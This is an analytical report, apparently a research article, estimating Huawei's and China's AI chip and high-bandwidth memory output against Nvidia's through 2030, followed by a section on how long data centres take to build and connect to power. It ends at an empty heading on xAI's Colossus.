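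Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 910Cs in 2026. At these yields, and with a fifth of the packages lost in assembly, making these chips would take about 11,000 wafers a month, or around a fifth of the capacity that Patel and colleagues estimated. Processors for 40 million Huawei phones would take about the same number. On these figures, SMIC should have plenty of wafers left for its other customers.

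But in practice SMIC's customers were queuing. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) called SMIC's 7 nm capacity a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reported that SMIC was using 93.7 percent of its capacity and had told customers to expect "fairer pricing". This figure covers all of SMIC's factories, most of which make older chips, so it is weak evidence about 7 nm capacity. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that the industry expected a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until at least the middle of 2028 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

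The most dramatic figures come from an opinion column, TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*. It puts Chinese demand in 2026 at 4.2 million AI chips and SMIC's supply at 2.6 million, with 43 percent of the capacity reserved for Huawei. The column names few sources, and its figures are hard to reconcile. It forecasts that SMIC will reach 70,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, so 2.6 million chips would mean only three or four per wafer, about half the number of 910Cs per wafer in the pessimistic calculation above.

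The disagreement may be partly because different companies face different shortages. Huawei is SMIC's most important customer for advanced chips and will probably run out of fast memory before it runs out of wafers. A start-up with low priority at SMIC is short of wafers even if SMIC's total capacity is several times what Huawei needs. Patel and colleagues may also have overestimated the capacity, or yields may be even worse than in this calculation. SMIC does not publish the figures that would settle the disagreement.

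Huawei is also building fabs through companies linked to it. Patel and colleagues cited reports that these fabs could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. In 2025, Tom's Hardware doubted that Huawei's own fab was good enough yet to make data-centre processors.

### The Ascend 950 beside Nvidia's chips

Huawei makes two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same logic dies. The 950PR has slower memory and is for processing an AI model's input, which takes a lot of arithmetic. The 950DT has faster memory, which helps with generating answers and training models.

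The table gives arithmetic speed in PFLOPS, or quadrillions of operations a second. Developers use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers where they can, because a chip processes more of them each second.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit PFLOPS | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 4-bit PFLOPS | 2 | 2 | Not supported | 13.5 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
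| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |

The Ascend 950 has half the 8-bit speed of the four-year-old H100. The B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT in 4-bit arithmetic but has only twice the memory bandwidth. The performance gap is therefore much smaller for work limited mainly by memory bandwidth.

The gap also narrows if buyers compare prices. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, the two chips offer equal bandwidth per dollar, and the B300 offers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported in September that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, citing tight supplies of components. If the increase came on top of Epoch AI's figure, the 950DT now costs $32,000 and the B300 is the better buy on both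 measures.

Epoch AI's production totals imply a rating of about 0.5 H100-equivalents (H100e) for the Ascend 950, compared with 0.8 for the 910C it replaces. The rating fell partly because the 910C doesn't support 8-bit numbers, so Epoch AI compares that chip with the H100 on 16-bit numbers. A developer who can use 8-bit numbers should still find the 950 somewhat faster. But the 950 also contains 40 percent less logic silicon. Huawei seems to have accepted a weaker chip so that SMIC could make many more. In the yield example above, a wafer of 950 dies provides over twice as much computing power, measured in H100e, as a wafer of 910C dies.

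The Ascend figures in the table are specifications that Huawei announced. Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had installed more than 1,000 large systems of linked 910Cs, and that systems based on the 950 were in large-scale commercial use, according to e-works' *智启新未来，打造智能世界的硅基黑土地*. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, or about 80,000 H100e.

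There is much less public evidence of how fast these processors do real work. The most informative case is probably DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The attempt used an earlier generation of Ascend, and the software has improved since. Even so, The Straits Times reported that in September 2026 leading Chinese developers still relied largely on Nvidia chips for training and used more domestic ones to run the finished models. DeepSeek's order for Inner Mongolia fits this pattern, since it is for running models.

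### Huawei brings its next chip forward

As of September 2025, Huawei planned to release the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028 (Caixin Global, 2025). A year later it split the 960 into two versions and brought both forward, the 960DT to the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR to the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 970 is still due in 2028, and a 980 is to follow in 2029.

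Huawei does not seem to have lowered the Ascend 960's performance target to meet the earlier date. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the processor at 2 PFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic. In 2026 Huawei announced a system of 4,096 Ascend 960s with 8,000 PFLOPS, or about 1.95 per processor.

The 960 can come early partly because it does not need a new process. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make it on N+3, like the 950, so most of the doubling has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Packaging them is hard but does not require better lithography. Huawei also gives up some of the yield it gained from smaller dies, and a fault in a bigger package wastes more good silicon and memory.

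Huawei said only that the 960DT would be "ready" in the first quarter, which may mean just that the design will be finished, and volume shipments come much later than that. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) found that some of the announced numbers still lacked a datasheet and Huawei had admitted it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand.

If the 960DT arrives on time, it will roughly halve the lead Nvidia was expected to have in 2027. Before the change, Epoch AI expected Nvidia's best processor that year to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 4-bit arithmetic, which implies about 35 PFLOPS for Nvidia against 2 for the Ascend 950. With an Ascend 960 at 4 PFLOPS, Nvidia's would be about 9 times as fast, still a somewhat wider gap than in 2026.

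The gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips will probably widen again in 2028, when Nvidia plans to release Feynman, a generation that will reportedly stack logic dies made on TSMC's 1.6 nm process. Huawei's Ascend 970 should come close to Nvidia's B200, but Nvidia launched that chip in late 2024, four years before the 970 is due.

### Stacking logic from 2030

To work within the limits of DUV, Huawei stacks two dies using a method it calls LogicFolding. The company designs one circuit across both dies, and a manufacturer bonds them face to face by joining copper pads on each. This fits about twice as many transistors in the same footprint, although they are still 5 to 7 nm transistors. Some signals can also cross directly to the other die instead of travelling along a long wire, which saves power and can let the chip run faster.

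Huawei plans to use the method in phones first. For its 2026 Kirin chip, which folds only part of the circuit, it reports 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre, 41 percent less power and a 13 percent higher peak clock speed. Huawei seems to count transistors differently from Epoch AI. It puts its unstacked 2025 chip at 155 million transistors per square millimetre, while Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million.

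An AI processor is much harder to stack than a phone chip. If a manufacturer bonds whole wafers together, it can't pick out the good dies beforehand, so a stack works only if both dies happen to be good. With the 70 percent yield assumed for phone dies, 49 percent of two-die stacks would work (0.7 × 0.7). At the same defect density, only about 12 percent of 800 mm² dies would be good, and little more than 1 percent of stacks would work. Testing dies first and bonding only the good ones would avoid most of this loss, but placing them one at a time is slower. Heat is also a problem, because an AI processor draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and the inner layer is hard to cool.

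These difficulties explain why the first Ascend with LogicFolding, the 990, is not due until 2030. Huawei aims to reach the density of a 1.4 nm process in 2031. Even if it succeeds, Epoch AI expects its stacked chips to use more power, cost more and have lower yields than single-layer chips made on a true 1.4 nm process. By then, Nvidia would also have been stacking much denser dies for about three years.

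LogicFolding is still a sensible bet for Huawei. Chinese firms have decades of experience in chip packaging, and the memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers this way in its storage chips. Export controls mostly don't cover the bonding machines, but they do cover some of the tools for etching and filling the connections that run through a die. Huawei would need those tools to stack three or more layers.

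### Which steps surprised outsiders

American officials repeatedly underestimated what China could do with DUV lithography. The controls of October 2022 aimed to stop Chinese fabs from making logic chips at 14 nm or below, but SMIC had made 7 nm chips the year before. When Huawei put a 7 nm SMIC chip in a phone in 2023, it was unclear how much further SMIC could refine the process without newer lithography machines. SMIC's more advanced N+3 process followed a little over two years later.

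Officials also underestimated Huawei's output. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI processors that year. Patel and colleagues considered that number far too low, and Epoch AI now puts the total at 800,000. But much of the difference came from TSMC dies and foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled, so the error was due as much to not counting these stocks as to not foreseeing SMIC's progress.

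Other steps took longer than people expected. Early in 2024 the press reported that SMIC would make 5 nm chips for Huawei that year, but at the end of 2025 SMIC's best process was still well short of 5 nm density. SMIC needed three years to go from its first 7 nm chip to producing large AI dies in quantity. Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia for training, seven years after Huawei launched its first Ascend training processor.

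SMIC moved fastest where it could use machines it already owned and methods TSMC had already tried. Few of those methods remain, because TSMC relied on EUV for 5 nm and everything after it. From N+4 onwards, SMIC and Huawei have to find methods that TSMC never needed, so they can no longer shorten the work by following a leader's example.

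## How much AI computing power can China produce, and why does memory limit it?

*Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, which Epoch AI last updated on September 24, 2026, estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). It estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million processors, totaling 23 million H100e. Huawei would make about a quarter as many processors as Nvidia but less than 4 percent as much computing power. Even at the ends of the confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, that figure rises to only 6 percent.

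Huawei accounts for roughly 80 percent of the AI computing power that Chinese companies make, so China's total for the year is probably about 1.1 million H100e. The total could be much higher if the companies had more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Chinese memory makers have barely started producing it, and Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM is running out.

### How memory makers build an HBM stack

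An HBM stack consists of eight or twelve memory dies on top of a base die, which connects them to the processor. The memory dies are a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. HBM is fast because it has so many connections, although each one is not especially fast. According to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), more than 1,000 wires connect a processor to one stack of HBM3E, a recent generation. A circuit board can't hold that many wires so close together, so the stack and the processor sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer, often of silicon, that carries the wiring.

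To make the memory dies, a manufacturer etches narrow holes into a DRAM wafer and fills them with metal. These through-silicon vias (TSVs) carry power and signals between layers of the stack. The manufacturer also adds tiny solder bumps, glues the wafer to a carrier for support, and grinds away the back to expose the ends of the vias. It tests the dies, cuts them apart and stacks the good ones with a machine called a bonder, which must align vias only about 40 micrometres apart. After another test, a packaging company mounts the stack beside the processor and tests the whole package.

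The vias take up a lot of space. SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, fits only slightly more than half as much data into a square millimetre of HBM3 as into its ordinary DDR4 memory. A company that switches wafers to HBM therefore gives up a lot of conventional memory, even if every stack works.

Many stacks do not work, because each added die is another chance to ruin the stack. If each bond succeeds with probability *p*, and the stack has *n* memory dies, the share of good stacks is

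*p*^*n*

| Chance that each bond succeeds | Good stacks with 8 dies | Good stacks with 12 dies |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |

One bad bond can waste all the good dies in a stack, so adding dies lowers output. Going from eight dies to twelve loses a beginner a third of its output if 90 percent of its bonds succeed, while an experienced manufacturer with a 99 percent success rate loses little.

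Actual losses are higher than the formula suggests, because small faults add up. A slight tilt in a few lower layers may be harmless there but leave the upper layers too crooked to connect. A die can also have a fault that the first test missed. Patel and colleagues think problems in the dies cause more losses than the stacking does, partly because the vias have to deliver enough power to the top of the stack. Mounting the stacks compounds the losses. If 97 percent of stacks survive mounting, every stack will work in 89 percent of processors that use four and 78 percent of those that use eight.

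Even SK Hynix, the market leader, depends on a few specialised suppliers. In April 2025 Hanmi, which made nearly all of SK Hynix's bonders, withdrew its service engineers after SK Hynix ordered machines from a competitor. Patel and colleagues thought that without the engineers, SK Hynix would have become unable, within months or perhaps weeks, to ship its most important products. The engineers returned after SK Hynix placed a small order with Hanmi.

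Chinese companies cannot buy Hanmi's newest bonders, but this may not matter much. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel and colleagues wrote that older machines could do the work more slowly at little extra cost, and that Japanese suppliers were still selling China the tools for making vias.

### CXMT and XMC start production

China's largest DRAM maker is CXMT, which the city of Hefei helped found in 2016. The city provided about 80 percent of the money for the first phase, and CXMT licensed patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory company. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) report in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025, after accumulating losses of almost 37 billion yuan. They expect it to have capacity for 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, close to the 385,000 of Micron, the American memory maker.

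Very little of this capacity makes HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used only 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2025, and that this will rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026. CXMT has a commercial reason to go slowly, since ordinary memory is in short supply worldwide and currently earns higher margins than HBM. The company's operating margin was about 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to press CXMT to make more HBM anyway. Allowing for this pressure, they forecast 55,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

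CXMT has repeatedly missed outsiders' expectations for HBM. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues expected its capacity for making vias to match Micron's by the end of that year. That forecast seems inconsistent with the 5,000 wafers that Wang and colleagues, at the same research firm, later reported. DigiTimes' *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* said CXMT had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei and planned large-scale production in 2026. Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that the company then delayed HBM3 until the second half of that year. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributed the delay in mass production to technical barriers and to requirements to use domestic suppliers.

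CXMT is starting on HBM3E, the generation after HBM3. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that it was making small quantities. In late October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that limited production would begin within two months. Only 20 to 30 percent of the chips meet specification, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix. Companies don't normally start production at such a low yield, but Chinese buyers pay several times the usual price for HBM through unofficial channels, so CXMT can probably sell whatever it makes. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* suggests that mass production could follow in 2027.

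CXMT's HBM3E is nominally one generation behind the HBM4 that Samsung already sells. But in tests it performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, which would put CXMT two generations behind. Analysts quoted by DigiTimes estimate the lag at three to four years.

Huawei also has its own supply chain, in which XMC, a Wuhan company, makes the memory wafers and SJSemi stacks and packages the dies. Both are on the US Entity List, and in August 2025 they had only enough capacity for research and development. A third Chinese company, JHICC, makes small amounts of the older HBM2E. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* forecast that CXMT and XMC would reach volume production of HBM3 in 2026 or 2027, but said a lack of assembly capacity could limit supply even if the dies were good enough.

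*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, November 25, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet. Huawei was shipping processors with what it called its own HBM, but didn't say who had made it.

### From memory wafers to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's estimate of how many processors Huawei can make with Chinese HBM starts from forecasts by Wang and colleagues. CXMT is due to reach 30,000 wafers a month, or 360,000 a year, only at the end of 2026. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished processor, so any that CXMT starts after July are too late to count toward that year's total. The gradual increase and the five-month lag cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter of the full annual rate, or about 90,000 wafers.

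Huawei has to share these with other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba. In the model, Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, whose output is assumed to be a tenth of CXMT's. The HBM goes into a version of the Ascend 950DT with four stacks of eight dies each.

| Step | Approximate result for 2026 |
|---|---|
| CXMT's year-end rate, if it ran all year | 360,000 wafers |
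| After allowing for the gradual increase and the five-month lag | 90,000 wafers |
| Huawei's share, plus XMC's wafers | 76,500 wafers |
| Good stacks, at 16 per wafer | 1.2 million |
| Processors assembled, with four stacks each | 300,000 |
| Working processors, if a fifth fail in packaging | 240,000 |
| Computing power, at 0.5 H100e each | 120,000 H100e |

The figure of 16 good stacks per wafer is inferred from the model's result of 240,000 processors. It looks realistic. At the density of SK Hynix's HBM3, a wafer has room for about 400 of these dies, or 50 stacks, so 16 good stacks would mean an overall yield of about 30 percent. That is at the top of the range Reuters reported a month after the model's last update.

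With SK Hynix's yield of 70 percent, the same wafers would be enough for more than 500,000 processors. Timing matters even more, since 30,000 wafers a month for a whole year would be enough for almost a million processors at the current yield. Much of the 2026 shortage is therefore due to lead time, as most of CXMT's new HBM capacity opens too late to increase that year's processor output.

### Where the memory for 1.5 million processors comes from

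Chinese HBM provides only about a seventh of Huawei's computing power in 2026.

| Processor | Source of memory | Units | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
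| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units. The breakdown is less certain. Epoch AI infers that the 950PR uses a relative of LPDDR, the memory in phones, partly from a photograph that appears to show the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. If what Huawei calls HBM is something slower, that might also explain some of the unidentified memory that Downing described. The figure for smuggled HBM is based on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative.

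The estimate for Chinese HBM may be too high, because Downing found no volume production with five weeks of the year left. Without any Chinese HBM, Huawei's total would still be about 760,000 H100e, or 3.3 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei's output in 2026 depends far more on the slower memory and the foreign stockpile.

The stockpile will not last, so Epoch AI also calculated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In that case, Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026, compared with 25 times as much when memory from every source is counted. In 2028, Nvidia would produce about 100 times as much, with nearly 100 million H100e to Huawei's roughly 1 million.

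The Chinese-HBM baseline somewhat understates how much computing power China can produce without foreign memory, because it leaves out the 950PR. If that processor's memory is Chinese, both kinds of domestic memory together support about 500,000 H100e in 2026, and Nvidia has a 46-fold lead. Huawei could keep making processors like the 950PR, but its published plans through 2029 include no others.

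### Why more memory will not be enough by 2028

When memory is the limit, the total computing power a company can produce equals its supply of usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) multiplied by the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's lead in total computing power would be its lead in HBM supply multiplied by its lead in computing power per gigabyte.

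| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | Nearly 200 times | About 100 times |

Even if Huawei could get as much HBM as Nvidia, Nvidia would still produce 2.7 times as much computing power in 2026 and 9 times as much in 2028. HBM would still limit how many processors Huawei could make in 2028, but the weakness of each processor would account for much more of the gap.

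Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow as CXMT starts more HBM wafers and improves its yield, even though Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls to 65 percent as other Chinese designers compete for it. The gap in computing power per gigabyte widens because by then Nvidia will mostly be making Rubin Ultra, which does 4-bit arithmetic at about nine times the speed of Huawei's Ascend 960.

This forecast depends heavily on how much memory Nvidia puts in Rubin Ultra. Early reports put it at 1 terabyte, but HBM is scarce for Nvidia too, and it has reportedly considered versions with as little as 192 gigabytes. The model uses 256 gigabytes. If each processor had 512 gigabytes, the same supply of HBM would be enough for only half as many processors, and Nvidia's lead in 2028 would be closer to 50-fold than 100-fold.

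Huawei could also use less memory per processor or add more logic silicon to each one, but it would then need more wafers from SMIC, and logic dies could become the bottleneck again. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

### The gap in memory bandwidth

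H100e measures arithmetic speed, but the speed of running an AI model usually depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read data from memory. To generate each token (a word or part of a word), the processor has to read the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and the model's record of the conversation. This reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

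Huawei compares better on total memory bandwidth. With Chinese HBM alone, it would ship 1.4 percent as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028. The Ascend 950DT has slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's 2026 processors, so the gap that year comes almost entirely from Huawei's smaller supply of HBM. By 2028 Nvidia will have almost three times as much bandwidth per gigabyte.

The combined rated bandwidth of all 1.5 million processors is between 5 and 6 percent of Nvidia's total in 2026, compared with less than 4 percent for arithmetic. The 950PR accounts for half of the units but less than a third of the bandwidth. Because China's share is higher for bandwidth than for arithmetic, a government that mainly wants to run finished models is somewhat less far behind than the H100e figures suggest. Neither measure includes software, where Nvidia is also ahead.

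### Other forecasts, and the case for 2030

McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, got similar percentages without modeling memory. He doubled the highest public estimates of Huawei's production, to be generous, and compared the result with the two companies' published plans for their processors.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's processors, generous case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
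| Nvidia's processors | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In McGuire's median case, Huawei makes half as many processors as in his generous case, and its share falls to 1 percent by 2027. The generous case turned out to be about right for 2025. Epoch AI now also estimates that Huawei made 800,000 processors that year, though some were weaker 910Bs. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, halfway between McGuire's two cases.

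The two forecasts differ most for 2027, because McGuire's generous case leaves out the memory shortage. Four million Ascend 950s would need about 16 million working stacks if they all used HBM, but Chinese companies can supply Huawei with only about 1.2 million in 2026. Huawei could reach 4 million only by using a lot of smuggled HBM or slower memory. McGuire wanted the United States to keep its export controls, so he had a reason to emphasise Huawei's weakness, but his assumptions about its production were not pessimistic.

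Wccftech's *China's largest memory manufacturer CXMT plans to allocate a large chunk* reported that CXMT would devote 20 percent of its output, or about 60,000 wafers a month, to HBM3. This is twice what Wang and colleagues expect at the end of 2026. If CXMT reached that level by then, Huawei could make about twice as many processors with Chinese HBM in the first half of 2027, assuming the same yield.

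Citrini Research expects CXMT to reach 350,000 wafers a month in 2026, as Wang and colleagues do, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*. The article also says that the Chinese government is pushing CXMT to share its technology with XMC and other memory makers. TweakTown reports that Citrini expects CXMT to have capacity for 950,000 wafers a month by 2030, and China as a whole 1.41 million. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to reach only 490,000 by 2030.

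In its own optimistic case, Epoch AI assumes that China will have an even higher capacity of 2 million wafers a month at the end of 2030, with 30 percent going to HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would produce roughly 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. With Citrini's 1.41 million wafers and the same share for HBM, the range would be about 8 to 13 million. These figures are rough because Huawei has not published specifications for the Ascend 980, the processor Epoch AI assumes it will be making.

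Even in the optimistic case, four years of extremely fast growth may leave Huawei no closer to Nvidia than it is now. Nvidia's output is expected to double roughly every year from 2026 to 2028. If it kept doing so, it would reach about 400 million H100e in 2030, or 27 times the middle of Huawei's optimistic range. In 2026, Nvidia's output is about 25 times Huawei's, counting all of Huawei's sources of memory. Huawei would be relying on Chinese HBM by 2030, though, which would be a considerable achievement.

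The formula for catching up gives a similar result on the Chinese-HBM baseline. Nvidia's lead halves between 2026 and 2028, so Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's grows by a factor of about 1.41 each year. At that pace, closing the remaining 100-fold gap would take another 13 years, until about 2041. Growth rates are unlikely to stay constant for that long, and Nvidia may well slow down first if it runs short of power, factories or customers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of all AI chips sold has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023.

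### How much of the world's AI computing power is in China?

China's share of the world's AI computing power is larger than its share of production because it has imported many processors. Customs and production data collected by Epoch AI suggest that 72 percent of the AI computing power made since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China made itself.

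ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that Chinese companies could use computing power equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips (H100e), or about an eighth of the world total, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing power Chinese AI models would need, was nearly the same.

| Source of China's AI computing power | ChinaTalk's estimate, H100e |
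|---|---|
| Rented from data centres abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Legally imported | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |

Without the rented processors, which are in other countries, the total is about 1.8 million H100e, or 9 percent of the world's, close to Epoch AI's figure of 10 percent. The rented share is also the least certain part. ChinaTalk puts it between 600,000 and 1.8 million.

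Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated performance, after the United States tightened its controls on the H20. But China is replacing imports with a much smaller supply. Chinese companies will produce 1.1 million H100e in 2026, less than 5 percent of Nvidia's output. In the third quarter alone, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of the AI processors it makes with Google, almost twice China's output for the whole year. If China had to rely entirely on its own processors, its share of the world's AI computing power would fall well below 10 percent as older imported chips wore out.

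## How quickly can a state build and power large compute clusters?

New processors need a building, a cooling system and a great deal of electricity before they can run. In *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate that a US developer typically needs about 18 months to get the first processors in a new AI data centre running if it generates its own power, and about 30 months if it waits for a grid connection. Some projects go much faster. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, took less than eight months at its second site in Memphis. In China, Huawei took 20 months at its flagship site in Inner Mongolia.

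Electricity is often what holds up American projects. China has plenty of electricity but too few processors to use it.

### From empty land to running processors

A developer first has to find a site, ask the local utility for power, and obtain permits, including air-quality permits for the backup diesel generators. A 100-megawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, so the utility has to study whether its lines and power stations can supply that much. If they can't, the utility has to add lines or build a substation, where transformers lower the voltage of the transmission lines to a level the site can use.

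A data centre is a fairly simple building compared with a chip factory, but it needs unusually strong power and cooling systems. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack of 72 processors uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Almost all of that power turns into heat, which chillers or cooling towers outside the building must remove. The processors usually arrive last, because they are the most expensive part and developers do not want to own them before there is power to run them.

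Much of this work can overlap. At Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, crews started clearing land in October 2023 and had finished the structure of the first building about 16 months later, in February 2025. The building was running by June. For another building there, Epoch AI assumes that installing the servers takes three months. A grid connection can take longer than all of this together, and then it determines the opening date.

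Phillips-Robins and colleagues started with 20 American projects in Epoch AI's database. Projects that relied mainly on their own generators took an average of 13 months from announcement or start of construction to first operation, while those that relied on the grid took 25. Their Carnegie estimates add five months to both averages because demand for grid connections has grown since the early projects and the database may over-represent unusually fast ones. The estimates allow another year for a 100-megawatt site to reach full capacity, and exclude most of the planning and land permitting before the announcement. The largest sites vary even more, taking from just over one year to about 3.6 years between construction and operation, according to *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

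The estimate for the United States is 24 months, averaged over both kinds of power supply. The United Arab Emirates takes 22 months, not counting delays from the war in Iran, while Britain takes 34, South Korea 40 and Germany 42. The figures outside the United States rely on fewer projects and considerable judgement, and the ten-country comparison excludes China. Single projects can fall far outside these averages. OpenAI had the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months, while the American company Colt opened a smaller data centre in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

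### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre $543 million, or about 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. That is more than the cost of doubling its electricity price ($441 million) or losing typical state tax breaks ($338 million).

The number is low relative to the site's income, which is nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, because the owner also buys the processors a year later and most of the income is postponed rather than lost. The Carnegie model discounts future money at about 6 percent a year. Delaying a project worth $10 billion by a year therefore reduces its present value to 10 / 1.06, or $9.43 billion, a loss of $570 million. The full model gives almost the same result.

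The $543 million is what an investor loses by waiting. A state racing a rival may lose much more, because the rival keeps building. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024. If that continues, and a state sets out to match today's largest site, the largest site will have about six times as much computing power after 18 months (2^(18/7)), when the state could finish if it generates its own power. It will have almost 20 times as much after 30 months, when the state could finish if it waits for the grid.

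### Why the American grid is slow

A new power plant, like a data centre, needs permission to connect to the grid. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) explains that grid operators put each proposed plant through a series of studies, which determine what new equipment the grid would need and who pays for it. The list of plants in this process is called the interconnection queue. The median project had spent 60 months in the queue in 2025, up from 20 months in 2005, according to the trade association Advanced Energy United (2026).

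Data centres take power from the grid rather than supply it, so they apply to the utility instead of joining this queue. The queue still affects them indirectly, because a utility that can't get new power plants connected has less power to offer new customers. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts the wait for power at more than five years in places such as Virginia, the largest American data-centre market. That is much longer than the Carnegie estimate of 30 months for grid projects, probably because developers who can choose a site avoid the most crowded regions.

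Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that the queue held 1,919 gigawatts of proposed plants at the end of June 2026, more than the capacity of all the power plants in the country today. The queue shrank by 13 percent in 2025, when developers withdrew a record 733 gigawatts, and by another 3.5 percent in the first half of 2026. In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates transmission between states, adopted major reforms to the interconnection process. According to the American Public Power Association, Berkeley Lab thought that grid operators' reforms and market conditions may have contributed to the withdrawals. The shorter queue helps the remaining plants, whose timelines have started to improve. But withdrawn plants will never generate electricity, so the shrinking queue is weak evidence that supply will soon catch up with demand.

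Projects with permission to connect also need equipment. The Rhodium Group report *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) lists backlogs of transformers and gas turbines among the main limits on new American power supply through 2030. Planned gas plants account for more than 400 gigawatts of the connection queue, and they compete for the same turbines as companies that want to generate power for their own data centres.

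The Carnegie figures help explain why high prices do not deter these buyers. If turbine prices double, a data centre that uses turbines until it can connect to the grid loses about $168 million over its lifetime, while a three-month delay costs it $178 million. Competing developers should therefore all be willing to pay double for turbines that arrive three months sooner. Their bidding determines who gets the turbines, but it increases supply only if manufacturers expand their factories.

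### How xAI built Colossus

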